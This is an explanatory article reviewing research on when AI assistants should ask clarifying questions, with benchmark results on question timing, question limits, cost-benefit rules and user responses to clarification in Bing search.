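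This method penalizes a message only if it exceeds a word limit, which in the main tests was 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. The penalty then rises to 1 at twice the limit, which equals the value of a perfect answer. This captures the effort of reading and typing better than the disruption of being interrupted, which even a five-word question causes.

### What REVOIR achieved

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that lists each question's possible meanings. One language model played the user and another scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, when the assistant's answer ended the conversation. ReAct is a common agent design in which a model reasons in words before each action.

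| Method | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, tightest word limits | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| Ordinary ReAct agent | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, loosest word limits | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| REVOIR changed to reduce uncertainty, loosest limits | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Agent shown the right answer | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR's main advantage here was that it asked half as many questions as the ReAct agent for answers of about the same quality. The version that aimed only to reduce uncertainty kept asking after its answers had stopped improving. With larger models, the ReAct agents asked very few questions, and REVOIR's answers scored higher than theirs.

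When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked about half as many questions. The average fell from 1.9 to 1.0 with the tightest word limits and from 5.6 to 2.6 with the loosest. The combined number of questions and corrections also fell at six of the seven settings. The ReAct agent asked more questions, rising from 3.8 to 4.5, although mistakes had become easier to fix.

More reasoning did not make ordinary agents better at deciding when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran a ReAct agent based on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. The researchers infer that the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer, not to consider whether it needed more information. A developer who raises the reasoning effort to improve an assistant's judgement about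 ambiguous requests may get one that guesses more often. REVOIR avoids this by making the comparison a fixed step in the program.

The gains were larger on ADAPT, a simulated kitchen where an agent prepares breakfast for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR met 56–59% of the preferences, compared with about 44% for a policy fine-tuned for the task in earlier work, and asked about a fifth as many questions. For these results, REVOIR received several users' preference profiles as examples. The 59% figure came from a test where those profiles included the test user's own, so the results for new users are more informative.

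| Method, tested on new users | Preferences met | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary ReAct agent | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR without example profiles | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Agent told all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR and the ReAct agent asked about the same number of questions, so the difference between them comes from which questions they asked and how they used the replies. Even without examples, asking two well-chosen questions helped almost as much as routinely asking 22.

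These savings require more computation. On CondAmbigQA, REVOIR with the tightest word limits used about 10,600 tokens per conversation, four times as many as the ReAct agent. It also looks only one question ahead. If someone orders a taxi without giving an address or a time, neither detail is enough on its own to book it, so asking for either one alone can seem worthless. Asking for both in one message avoids the problem.

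The test users were simulated, but the researchers also had nine people read some of the conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. In six of the others, people were satisfied with an answer that conflicted with what they were supposed to have meant. Real users know their own intentions better than people playing a part, but the result still suggests that an assistant shouldn't rely on users to correct its mistakes.

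### Higher stakes justify more questions

Dong and colleagues tested how the value of information changes with the stakes. Their agent played a guessing game with 100 animals, where a right answer was worth 1 point, and diagnosed patients from a list of 15 diseases, where it was worth 10. Each question lost the agent 0.05 points in both tasks. The researchers compared this agent with one that kept asking until it was 90% confident.

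In one animal game, the value-of-information agent guessed "alpaca" after eight questions, although it was only 55% confident. The agent with the fixed cutoff needed 17 questions to reach 90% confidence and made the same correct guess. In one diagnosis, the fixed-cutoff agent stopped after nine questions, wrongly 90% confident that the patient had irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent estimated that another question was still worth 0.70 points, 14 times the penalty for asking it. It asked 13 questions in total and correctly diagnosed constipation.

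The researchers picked these two cases to illustrate the method, and the overall results are less clear-cut. The next table shows average scores for the two tasks combined, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, after subtracting a penalty for asking questions. For each penalty size, it lists only the best of the alternatives, which include fixed numbers of questions and several confidence cutoffs.

| Cost of each question | Value of information | Best alternative |
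|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

At low costs, the method beat even alternatives chosen with hindsight, which is useful because a developer who sets a cutoff in advance doesn't know which will work best. At the highest cost, 0.20, it did worse than never asking. An agent with accurate estimates would have stopped asking at that cost, so this one must have overestimated how much its questions would help. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. For what appears to be the same test at a cost of 0.05, an appendix reports 4.05 for the method and 3.79 for a model that decided for itself when to stop.

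On a shopping task with GPT-4.1 and the same penalty per question, never asking scored 0.54 and the value-of-information agent scored 0.52. The researchers had removed details such as size and colour from the shoppers' requests, but the agent still found fairly suitable products without them. A missing detail is a reason to ask only if a wrong guess would matter enough to justify the question.

### Missing details in a tool call

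When an assistant acts through tools, the tools' definitions help show what information is missing. For example, a tool for cancelling subscriptions might need the name of the service and whether to pause or end the subscription. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026) use these definitions to choose which question to ask.

Their system, SAGE-Agent, first has a language model write possible tool calls, leaving unknown details blank. It treats details the user has given as certain, and if a blank detail has a fixed list of possible values, it treats those values as equally likely. Suppose a user with two subscriptions says "cancel my subscription", and each subscription can be either paused or ended. The request could mean four calls, each with a probability of 25%. Asking which service they mean would raise the chance of making the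 right call to 50%, so that question is worth 25 percentage points. Asking about both details would raise the chance to 100%, so it is worth 75.

The system then subtracts a penalty for each time it has already asked about the same detail. In the experiments, the penalty was 50 points, so the system would not ask about the service again to gain 25 points. It stops asking when the best remaining question would add less than a tenth of the leading call's current probability, when that probability is high enough, or when it reaches a limit on questions.

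Suri and colleagues tested the system on ClarifyBench, which covers documents, vehicle controls, share trading, travel and file management. On ambiguous requests, the system using GPT-4o made 59.7% of the required tool calls correctly and asked 1.39 questions per task. The best of the other methods, which gave the model the tool definitions in its prompt, got 55.7% right with 2.56 questions. The repetition penalty cut the number of questions by 18–27% and changed accuracy by less than three percentage points, so most of the questions it removed were unnecessary.

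The system still asked 1.08 questions per task when the user had supplied every detail. This may be partly because the method penalizes repeating a question but not interrupting the user. Its value calculation ignores stakes, so choosing the wrong font counts the same as deleting the wrong file. The method also treats all values as equally likely, which is often a poor guess. Someone who says "cancel" probably wants to end the subscription, not pause it, and asking may annoy them. An assistant could use the tool definitions to find what is missing and the costs in the two-reading rule to judge whether it matters.

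### Alternatives to asking

The two-reading rule compares asking the user with making a bare guess, but the assistant has better options than guessing. It can state its assumption, cover each reading, or produce a first version that the user can easily change or undo.

Stating an assumption can make answering better than asking. Suppose users would notice half of all wrong answers if the assistant replied only "Edmund Gwenn", and 90% if it replied "Edmund Gwenn, in the 1947 film". With the earlier numbers for the film question and a loss of 0.3 for each wrong answer the user has to correct, stating the assumption reduces the expected loss from guessing from 0.13 to 0.074. Asking has a loss of 0.1, so the assistant should ask if it would otherwise give a bare guess, but answer if it can state its assumption. It should put the assumption next to the answer, where the user will see it, rather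 than in a general warning at the end.

An assistant that covers both readings doesn't need the user to notice an assumption. It could reply, "Edmund Gwenn in 1947 and Richard Attenborough in 1994." This is better than asking when reading the extra answer takes the user less effort than answering a question. A second name takes a moment to read, but a second set of instructions for a different phone could take minutes. Each added reading also gives the user more to read, while the answer to a single question can often show which of many readings the user meant.

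Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, build this comparison into a scoring rule for assistants:

score = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer.

If covering several readings raises expected accuracy by δ points and adds *m* words, it beats a single guess when β*m* is less than δ. A question that raises accuracy by the same amount beats a guess when α is less than δ. The best response to the same request can therefore depend on the setting. On a large screen, extra words add little burden, so covering several readings is usually best. Over a voice connection, the user has to listen to every word, so a short question may be better. If the user has no patience for either, the assistant should guess.

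In the CondAmbigQA tests, covering several readings of a question sometimes worked better than asking the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering directly with some reasoning, scored higher than the interactive methods with the same model, including REVOIR. It often listed an answer for every meaning it could identify. For the Santa question, it covered the two films and three television versions. The scoring did not penalize length, so the result is weak evidence of whether users would prefer such lists. Long lists also include versions on which the model is less reliable. It named Macdonald Carey for the 1959 broadcast, but Ed Wynn played the part.

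Covering every reading is less practical for recommendations, where a user may have several unstated requirements. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 and film requests in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*. Each simulated user had up to four requirements but might reveal only one or none. Hedged replies, which offered films for different possible tastes, matched the user's requirements less well on average than direct recommendations, because many of the films were for tastes the user didn't have. When most requirements were missing, the best recommendations came from asking up to three questions first.

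Herlihy and colleagues also found that replies with a few questions were shorter than direct or hedged ones. But they measured only the length of the first reply, not the time users spend answering the questions and then reading the recommendations. Their simulated users always answered when the assistant asked about one of their requirements.

A reversible first version is most useful when the task is an action or a piece of writing. Suppose the assistant moves the old client folder to a recycle bin instead of deleting it. If it moved the wrong folder and the user notices before the bin is emptied, the mistake costs 0.5 to fix instead of 6. If the user is sure to notice in time, the expected cost of guessing is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, well below the cost of a question. If the chance of noticing is less than about 73%, the assistant should still ask. Telling the user which folder it moved, and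 where, makes noticing much more likely.

Likewise, an assistant can save an email as a draft instead of sending it, or write one paragraph of a speech before the rest. A draft can also help users who don't yet know what they want, because many people find it easier to object to a tone than to describe one in advance. But a draft the user rejects can still waste their time. If the assistant spends an hour on a 20-page report for the wrong audience, the user has lost that hour and must read enough of the report to notice the mistake. A short question or an outline would have taken less time.

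### When the estimates are poor

All of these comparisons require estimates of how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be, and there are good reasons to doubt that assistants can make them. Su and Cardie's models were mostly poor at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. Dong and colleagues found that their models' confidence in their leading guesses matched how often those guesses were right reasonably well for animals, but less well for medical diagnosis, where mistakes do more harm. REVOIR's probabilities come from 0-to-10 ratings that a model makes up. The figures for how bad each outcome would be are no more reliable, since the researchers mostly chose them instead of measuring them with users.

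How a system represents its guesses can matter as much as its rule for choosing between asking and acting. On ADAPT, REVOIR did best when it tracked the probability of each preference separately. When it used the same rule but tracked complete sets of preferences, with no example profiles, it met only 33% of new users' preferences, slightly fewer than the ordinary ReAct agent.

One reply to this objection is that small errors usually do little harm, because they change the decision only when asking and answering are nearly equal in value. Suppose the assistant has a 92% chance of being right about the film, with no correction possible, but estimates 88%. It asks when it should have answered, and the user loses only 0.02. For the folder, any loss above 1 justifies a question at 95% confidence, so the assistant needs only a rough idea of how bad a permanent deletion would be.

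Large errors in confidence still matter when the stakes are high. If the assistant is 99% sure of the folder but is right only 90% of the time, it will delete without asking, and the user will be 0.5 worse off on average than if it had asked. A developer can guard against this by requiring confirmation for every irreversible action, whatever the model's confidence. The assistant will then ask some unnecessary questions, which is usually acceptable if such actions are rare.

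Simpler methods have the same problem because they also rely on estimates. An assistant that asks whenever it is less than 90% sure needs an accurate confidence estimate just as much, and it treats a question as exactly a tenth as bad as a mistake, whether the mistake is a wrong actor or a lost folder. Writing down how bad each outcome is at least lets a developer see and change those values.

The estimates can also be improved. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model estimate its confidence in the next action separately from its doubt about the request, so that a hard task isn't mistaken for an unclear one. This produced the best results with several models on tests with deliberately unclear requests, but the paper describes such prompting methods as proofs of concept and recommends training models to make the distinction. *Calibrate-Then-Act*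 (2026) finds that starting probabilities that match how often things turn out to be true are key to deciding well whether further exploration is worth the resources it takes.

Berant and colleagues told models the penalty for each question and each word, but even strong models failed to adjust their behaviour, including when they reasoned about which response would score best. After training, a model did adjust, even to penalties it had not seen before. Without such training, it is safer to let ordinary software do the arithmetic, as REVOIR does, and use the model only for the guesses and ratings.

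Someone still has to estimate how much a question burdens the user. This varies between people and from moment to moment, and asking users about it would itself interrupt them. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring it from users' preferences or feedback, but leave that for future work. Until then, a developer can start with a rough default and raise it when the user is driving or has just told the assistant to get on with it.

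## When to ask during a long task, and how many questions

In a task with many steps, a wrong guess also spoils the work built on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly report before discovering that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Asking at the second action would have prevented nearly all of the wasted work.

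Asking early has a drawback too. An agent that hasn't opened the files doesn't know what they contain or which choices will matter, so it may ask for something it could have found in the files, or miss the question that turns out to be important. For example, an agent in *PersonaCUABench* asked which year the user meant before checking which years the site covered.

An agent can avoid much of this conflict by doing its work in the right order. It has to read the accounts for either kind of quarter, so it loses nothing by reading them before it asks. But the table depends on which kind the user means. If the agent is 80% sure that the user means calendar quarters and starts building on that assumption, each action on the table has a 20% chance of being wasted, so delaying the question for ten actions wastes two on average. This suggests asking after the agent has done the reading it needs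 either way, but before it starts any work that depends on the answer.

### What a missing detail does to a long task

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much missing details matter in long tasks. They started with complete instructions from three existing tests: MCP-Atlas, where agents use a range of online tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; and SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real code. They then removed one or two details from each task. The details were of four kinds:

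- **Goal:** what to produce, such as who a summary is for and how long it should be.
- **Constraint:** a rule or limit, such as the budget for a flight.
- **Input:** where to find something, such as which dataset is the latest.
- **Context:** background knowledge, such as which people "the team" refers to.

The researchers tried three ways of removing a detail. In one task, which asked for sky-blue header cells and gave the exact colour code, they could delete the colour, replace it with a vague phrase ("a specific shade of blue"), or replace it with a generic one ("an appropriate color"). In a trial on about 230 versions of the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% after deletion, 27.5% with generic wording, and 19.2% with vague wording. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase leads agents to guess confidently, while a missing detail is easier to notice. Their final set uses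 only deletion, so it may understate how often agents go wrong when a real user writes "the file" and has a particular one in mind.

They also ran agents on each version to see whether the missing detail mattered. Sometimes every attempt failed, sometimes the results varied, and sometimes the agent worked out the detail and succeeded anyway. They discarded versions that had become different but valid tasks, which left 285. For example, removing the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a request that an agent can still fulfil.

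Five models succeeded on an average of 96% of MCP-Atlas tasks when the instructions were complete and 44% when details were missing. A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. When the models could question a simulated user who knew the missing details, they succeeded on 73%, so asking recovered a little over half of the loss. Asking helped less on the other two tests, raising the success rate from 30% to 37% on TheAgentCompany and from 73% to 79% on SWE-Bench Pro.

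Asking helped mainly where the missing detail was essential. When it could ask, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 14% to 70% on the MCP-Atlas versions that agents had consistently failed, but only from 73% to 77% on those with varying results. The benefit also depended on whether the agent actually asked. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and improved from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%.

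### How quickly a late answer loses its value

Gulati and colleagues took 84 of these versions, prevented the agent from asking questions, and controlled when it learned the missing detail. A program inserted the detail in a message from the user, such as a casual remark that the file should be in CSV format, not JSON. The message arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the task, measured against the number of actions the same model usually needed with complete instructions.

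They expected the value of a detail to fall as the agent did more work that depended on it:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × [1 − C(t)]

Here *V*(*t*) is the value of learning the detail after *t* actions, and *C*(*t*) is the share of those actions that depended on it. The value of learning the goal should fall quickly because the goal affects almost everything an agent does, while the value of learning a data source should fall more slowly because it affects only the steps that use the data. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo its work, which is often too strict. If the first action depends on the goal, *C*(1) is 1 and the formula treats learning the goal as worthless from then on, even if the agent could just repeat that action.

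The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, depending on when the detail arrived.

| Missing detail | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
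| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that details about the goal lose nearly all their value after the first 10% of the work, while details about inputs stay useful until about halfway. The first row fits the claim about goals. MCP-Atlas tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point comes after one or two actions. The second row gives little support to the claim about inputs. An answer at the halfway point was only three points better than no answer, or about one extra success across 28 combinations of task and model.

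Late answers were much more useful on SWE-Bench Pro. Even 90% of the way through a task, details about the goal raised success by 25 points and details about inputs by 12. This contradicts the paper's statement that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Late answers may still have helped because a coding agent can often rewrite its work. TheAgentCompany adds little evidence, because agents succeeded on at most 29% of its tasks even with complete instructions.

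A late answer can still lead to a good result, but the agent may have wasted work before receiving it. The researchers counted the actions an agent took before the answer arrived that it did not take when given complete instructions. On TheAgentCompany, the share of such actions rose from zero when the answer came at the 10% point to 21.7% when it came at the 90% point. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. Some of these actions were useful exploration, so the figures are upper limits on the waste.

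The experiment supports asking early, especially about the goal, but it doesn't test the possible benefit of waiting. The program always supplied the right detail, whereas a real agent has to work out what to ask, and may do that better once it has seen more of the task.

### Questions during research

In *IDRBench*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) let agents choose their own questions at different stages of a long research task. The agents plan the research, search the web, and write a long report. The researchers took 100 detailed requests, half in English and half in Chinese, and had a language model shorten each by 10% to 90%. Each request came with an existing report that matched the original version. A simulated user consulted this report to answer questions about scope and emphasis, and the final score measured how closely the agent's report resembled it.

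In one test, an agent could consult the user once while planning, up to three times while searching, and once before writing. With this option, the average score of seven models rose by 6.39 points on a 100-point scale. Models that consulted the user more often did not always gain more. Grok 4.1 Fast consulted the user 1.08 times per task and gained 7.97 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 3.41 times and gained 6.43.

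To compare the stages, Feng and colleagues repeated 30 of the tasks with two models and allowed questions at only one stage at a time.

| When the agent could ask | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.7 | 53.5 |
| While planning | 75.8 | 62.3 |
| While searching | 75.3 | 57.7 |
| Before writing | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| At all three stages | 78.4 | 63.2 |

Planning was the best single stage for asking questions with both models, even though it allowed only one exchange and the search stage allowed three. Asking only during planning gave Llama about 90% of the gain from asking at every stage, but it gave Gemini less than half, so questions during the research were also valuable. An agent should therefore ask about scope before it starts searching, but still be able to go back to the user if the search turns up a choice that nobody could have foreseen.

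Reports improved in 74.4% of cases and got worse in 19.9%. The questions may not have caused all the declines, since an agent can do better or worse by chance when it repeats a task. The scoring favours asking, because the simulated user had the report that the agent was supposed to match. When two people replaced the simulated user on ten tasks, Gemini's average score still rose from 71.3 to 76.8, compared with 78.4 with the simulated user. Asking questions also raised the average cost of a Claude Sonnet 4.5 report from $0.99 to $2.22.

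### How often agents stop to ask

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask. Each model completed 100 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks with a detail missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, which is harsh, since every task had something missing. They also conclude that the models asked too late about goals, but they base this mostly on MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, the timing of an answer about the goal made no reliable difference.

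Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest set of figures on everyday use, covering 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a summary by the software vendor Cosmic, Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn is the work Claude does between one user message and the next.

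Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for these stops. Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather test results and other diagnostic information (21%). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Another 12% were to get passwords or other access, and 11% were to get approval. When users interrupted, they most often did so to supply technical context or a correction (32%). Claude might sometimes have gotten this information sooner by asking at the right time. Users changed the requirements in 5% of interruptions.

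Experienced Claude Code users interrupt it more often than new users do, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They are also more likely to let it act without approving each step. An experienced user who is watching the work can catch some wrong assumptions without being asked, but only if the agent makes them visible.

Independent data show far fewer questions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 4.5%. Baumann and colleagues note that Claude Code asked much less often than in Anthropic's data, but they don't explain why. They may have counted only uses of Claude Code's question tool, which would miss questions in ordinary text. The users also differ, since about 16% of the sessions come from the code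 repository of the company that makes the recording software.

After roughly 46% of prompts, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. Some of these corrections supplied missing information, so agents that ask in only 3% of turns are probably missing some useful chances to ask. Asking would not have prevented every problem, though, because a question to the user can't prevent an ordinary programming error.

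The SWE-chat data also suggest that a good time to ask is when the agent submits a plan. Plan submissions made up only 0.1% of tool calls by Claude Code and the other agents, but they were the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Users often stepped in after seeing the plan and before the agent had changed any code. A plan that states its assumptions lets users correct several at once, before any work depends on them.

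Questions late in a task may have a different purpose. *Ask, Don't Equip* is a case study of one project to speed up low-level code.

*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) counts 35 structured questions, 24 of which let the user accept the current result or stop. Such a question can prevent pointless work, but it can also end a task when the agent could still improve the result.

A question also holds up the work until somebody answers. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, describes a version released on July 1, 2026 that gave the user 60 seconds to reply before the agent carried on without an answer, and calls this a "misfeature". A time limit keeps a long task moving when the user has left, but the agent then has to guess about something it thought was worth asking. Guessing is reasonable if the user can easily reverse the choice, but otherwise it is dangerous.

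### Telling the agent how busy the user is

The right number of questions depends partly on the user, so Pu and colleagues tested whether an agent would adjust how many it asked if told about the user's situation. They added one of three notes to the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas. One described a supervisor sitting with the agent and waiting to answer questions. Another described a user doing other work but available. The third described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure.

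The score in the table is the average share of each task's checkpoints that the agent passed, over 300 attempts.

| What the agent was told | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No way to ask | 0 | 39.3% |
| Busy executive | 124 | 56.0% |
| No note about the user | 186 | 62.6% |
| Available, but doing other work | 241 | 63.1% |
| Supervisor waiting to help | 266 | 64.9% |

The agent asked the executive fewer than half as many questions as it asked the supervisor, and the extra questions brought diminishing gains. With the executive, it asked 124 questions, which raised the score by 16.7 points. With no note, it asked 62 more and gained another 6.6 points. With the supervisor, it asked 80 more than that and gained only another 2.3 points. Those last 80 questions would be hard to justify for a user whose time is valuable.

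The agent was also fairly selective, averaging 0.99 questions per attempt when the missing detail was essential and a supervisor was waiting, but 0.22 when the detail was harmless and the user was a busy executive. However, besides describing the user, the supervisor note included an instruction not to guess, and the executive note included one to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The experiment therefore shows that such instructions work, but not that an agent would draw the same conclusions just from seeing that a user's calendar is full.

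Agents in *PersonaCUABench* also responded to what users said they wanted. When a task involved taking an action and the user wanted to review it first, agents asked in 78% of cases, mostly for confirmation, compared with 16% when the user had told them to go ahead.

### Limits of one to three questions

A developer can also set a firm limit on the number of questions. Zhang and colleagues tested limits of one, two and three questions with eight models in four customer-service settings: a shop, an airline, a telecom company and the simulated shopping site WebShop. The simulated customers started with a general request and gave details only when asked. Once an agent reached its limit, the program blocked further questions and the agent had to continue without them. Identity checks and confirmations required by company policy did not count toward the limit.

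Their measure of the user's effort, which charges one to three units for each question, is this sum over all the questions in a session:

attention cost = Σ [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)]

Here *r* is a language model's rating, from 0 to 20, of how easy the question is to read, and *v* is its rating, from 0 to 10, of how worthwhile the question is. A clear and useful question with *r* = 18 and *v* = 9 has a penalty of 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 units. An equally clear question that was hardly worth asking, with *v* = 2, has a penalty of 1 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.9 units.

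A question gets a high value only if it passes four tests:

- The answer isn't already in the conversation.
- The agent can't retrieve it with its tools.
- The task needs it.
- The user can supply it.

The model that rates the question receives the conversation up to that point, but not the user's reply or the outcome. A sensible question therefore isn't rated lower because the user gave an unhelpful answer.

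How tiring a conversation is seems to depend more on the value of the assistant's questions than on their length. When two conversations had the same number of questions, the value ratings alone matched people's judgements of which was more tiring in 73.6% of cases, close to the 75% for the full formula. The number of words in the questions matched those judgements in only 56.7% of cases, little better than chance. The comparison used just two annotators, who read the conversations but did not have to answer the questions.

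The next table shows average results across the eight models. Reward is the official task score out of 100.

| Limit on questions | Reduction in attention cost | Reward | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Three | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| Two | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| One | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |

Judging the limits on questions by share of total reward makes them look better than they are, because agents earned about 35 points without asking anything. Unlimited questions added only about 14 points, and limiting agents to one question cut that gain in half.

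Even so, a limit can be worthwhile. On average, unlimited asking gained 3.5 points of reward per unit of the user's attention, but the questions that a limit of three would have prevented gained only 1.8. The limit is therefore better for a user who would give up more than about two points of reward to save one unit of attention, while a user who cares more about the result is better off letting the agent keep asking.

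Softer methods reduced attention cost less. Telling agents to ask sparingly cut it by only 16%, and Zhang and colleagues' adaptation of Dong and colleagues' value-of-information method raised it slightly. Their version scored questions by how much the answers would reveal about the user's needs, not by how much they would improve the result.

### Why one limit does not suit every agent

Some agents can gain much more from each question than others. In the telecom tasks, with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 and scored 5.5 points higher than when it didn't ask. GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher, about 20 times as much per question. A limit of two questions would hardly affect GPT-6 Astra's average session, while GPT-4.1 would lose most of its questions but could lose only a few points.

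Agents that are better at asking should be allowed more questions. Zhang and colleagues calculated the best limit for each model, assuming that a user values one unit of attention at three points of reward. The limit was two or three questions for GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, and one for the other five models. A developer who sets the same limit for every model will either restrict the good askers too much or let the poor ones waste the user's time.

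The right limit also depends on the task. The researchers tried limits of one to eight questions on research tasks where the simulated user had between 2 and 20 clues and revealed one per question. The limits reduced attention cost by only 15.6% on average and lowered reward by 3.1 points. At the same valuation of three points per unit, users were better off with no limit. If a task has many hidden details and each one narrows the search, a limit that suits a product return is too low.

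### Checking each question before sending it

A limit on the number of questions doesn't stop an agent from asking bad ones. In a long session, for example, the agent may ask for something the user said 20 messages earlier. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a review before each question. The same model checks the proposed question against a memory of the session and approves it, replaces it with a better one, or blocks it.

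The memory holds the user's original request and every later reply, word for word. The model can add to these records but can't change them. The model also keeps a summary of the task, which it can revise, with links to the message or tool result behind each entry. Keeping the user's words separate from what the model has looked up helps prevent it from assuming, for example, that a customer wants to exchange their order for a larger size just because that size is in stock.

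At the same limits, the review reduced attention cost by another 12.7%, while reward fell from 44.7 to 43.9. It removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less, but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more. Without the memory, the review removed good and bad questions alike and lowered reward by 0.7 points compared with asking the same amount without a review. Keeping only the summary recovered part of the benefit. The full method added 1.8 model calls and about 15,000 tokens to an average session, which is some added expense for the developer.

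The benefit also depends on how much information users volunteer. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, the review raised reward by 11.7 points when simulated users disclosed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the tests' original instructions. Real customers also vary in how much they volunteer, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know which version of the simulated users is more realistic.

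### Questions that agents never ask

An evaluation that judges only the questions an agent asks will miss the ones it should have asked. In the WebShop experiments, researchers shortened each shopper's request to something like "Find me milks & creams" and withheld an average of 7.1 requirements, such as package size, dietary needs and maximum price. Even with no limit on questions, agents obtained only 31.1% of the withheld requirements, or about two per shopper.

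Instead of asking more questions, the agent could have asked broader ones. The simulated shopper could reveal several requirements in one reply if asked about them, so one question about size, diet and budget could have obtained more than three narrow ones. *PersonaCUABench* also found that agents often chose their questions poorly. Of 609 questions, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24% were about one the user had left out.

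On WebShop, agents with the memory review obtained 2.9 percentage points fewer of the withheld requirements than agents that asked equally often without it, because the review mistook options on product pages for the shopper's choices. When Zhang and colleagues required the review to give a reason based on actual evidence before blocking a question, the difference shrank to 1.4 points, and reward rose by 5.2 points on the three models they tested. The same change didn't help with the retail tasks during development, so developers would need to test it on their own kind of request before relying on it.

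## How to word a question, and how users respond

Unlike simulated users, real people may overlook a question or decide that replying isn't worth the trouble. Evidence about wording therefore has to come from real people, and there is much less of it than evidence about when to ask.

### What people clicked on in Bing

The largest records of how users respond to clarifying questions come from web search, before chat assistants were common. Microsoft's search engine Bing added a panel above some search results with a clarifying question and two to five clickable answers. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) studied 74.6 million appearances of this panel.

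Questions that fit only some searches, such as "Who are you shopping for?", got far more clicks than questions that would fit almost any search, such as "What would you like to know about...?". The gap between question types reached 500%. The number of options hardly mattered. Panels with two options got 5% fewer clicks than average, and those with three to five got 3–5% more.

These comparisons don't prove that the wording made the difference. Bing presumably asked who people were shopping for only when they seemed to be shopping, and shoppers may click more anyway. Sessions in which people used the panel also showed 16.6% less dissatisfaction than Bing searches overall, but many of those searches had no panel, so that comparison is weak too.

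*MIMICS* (Zamani, Quispe and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of click data that Microsoft released from Bing. The largest part has 414,362 searches with one panel each. Bing had shown each panel at least ten times, but only 17% got any clicks. The sample was not meant to represent Bing's overall click rate, and 95% of the panels used the generic instruction "Select one to refine your search". Still, the data are a useful corrective to tests in which the user always replies.

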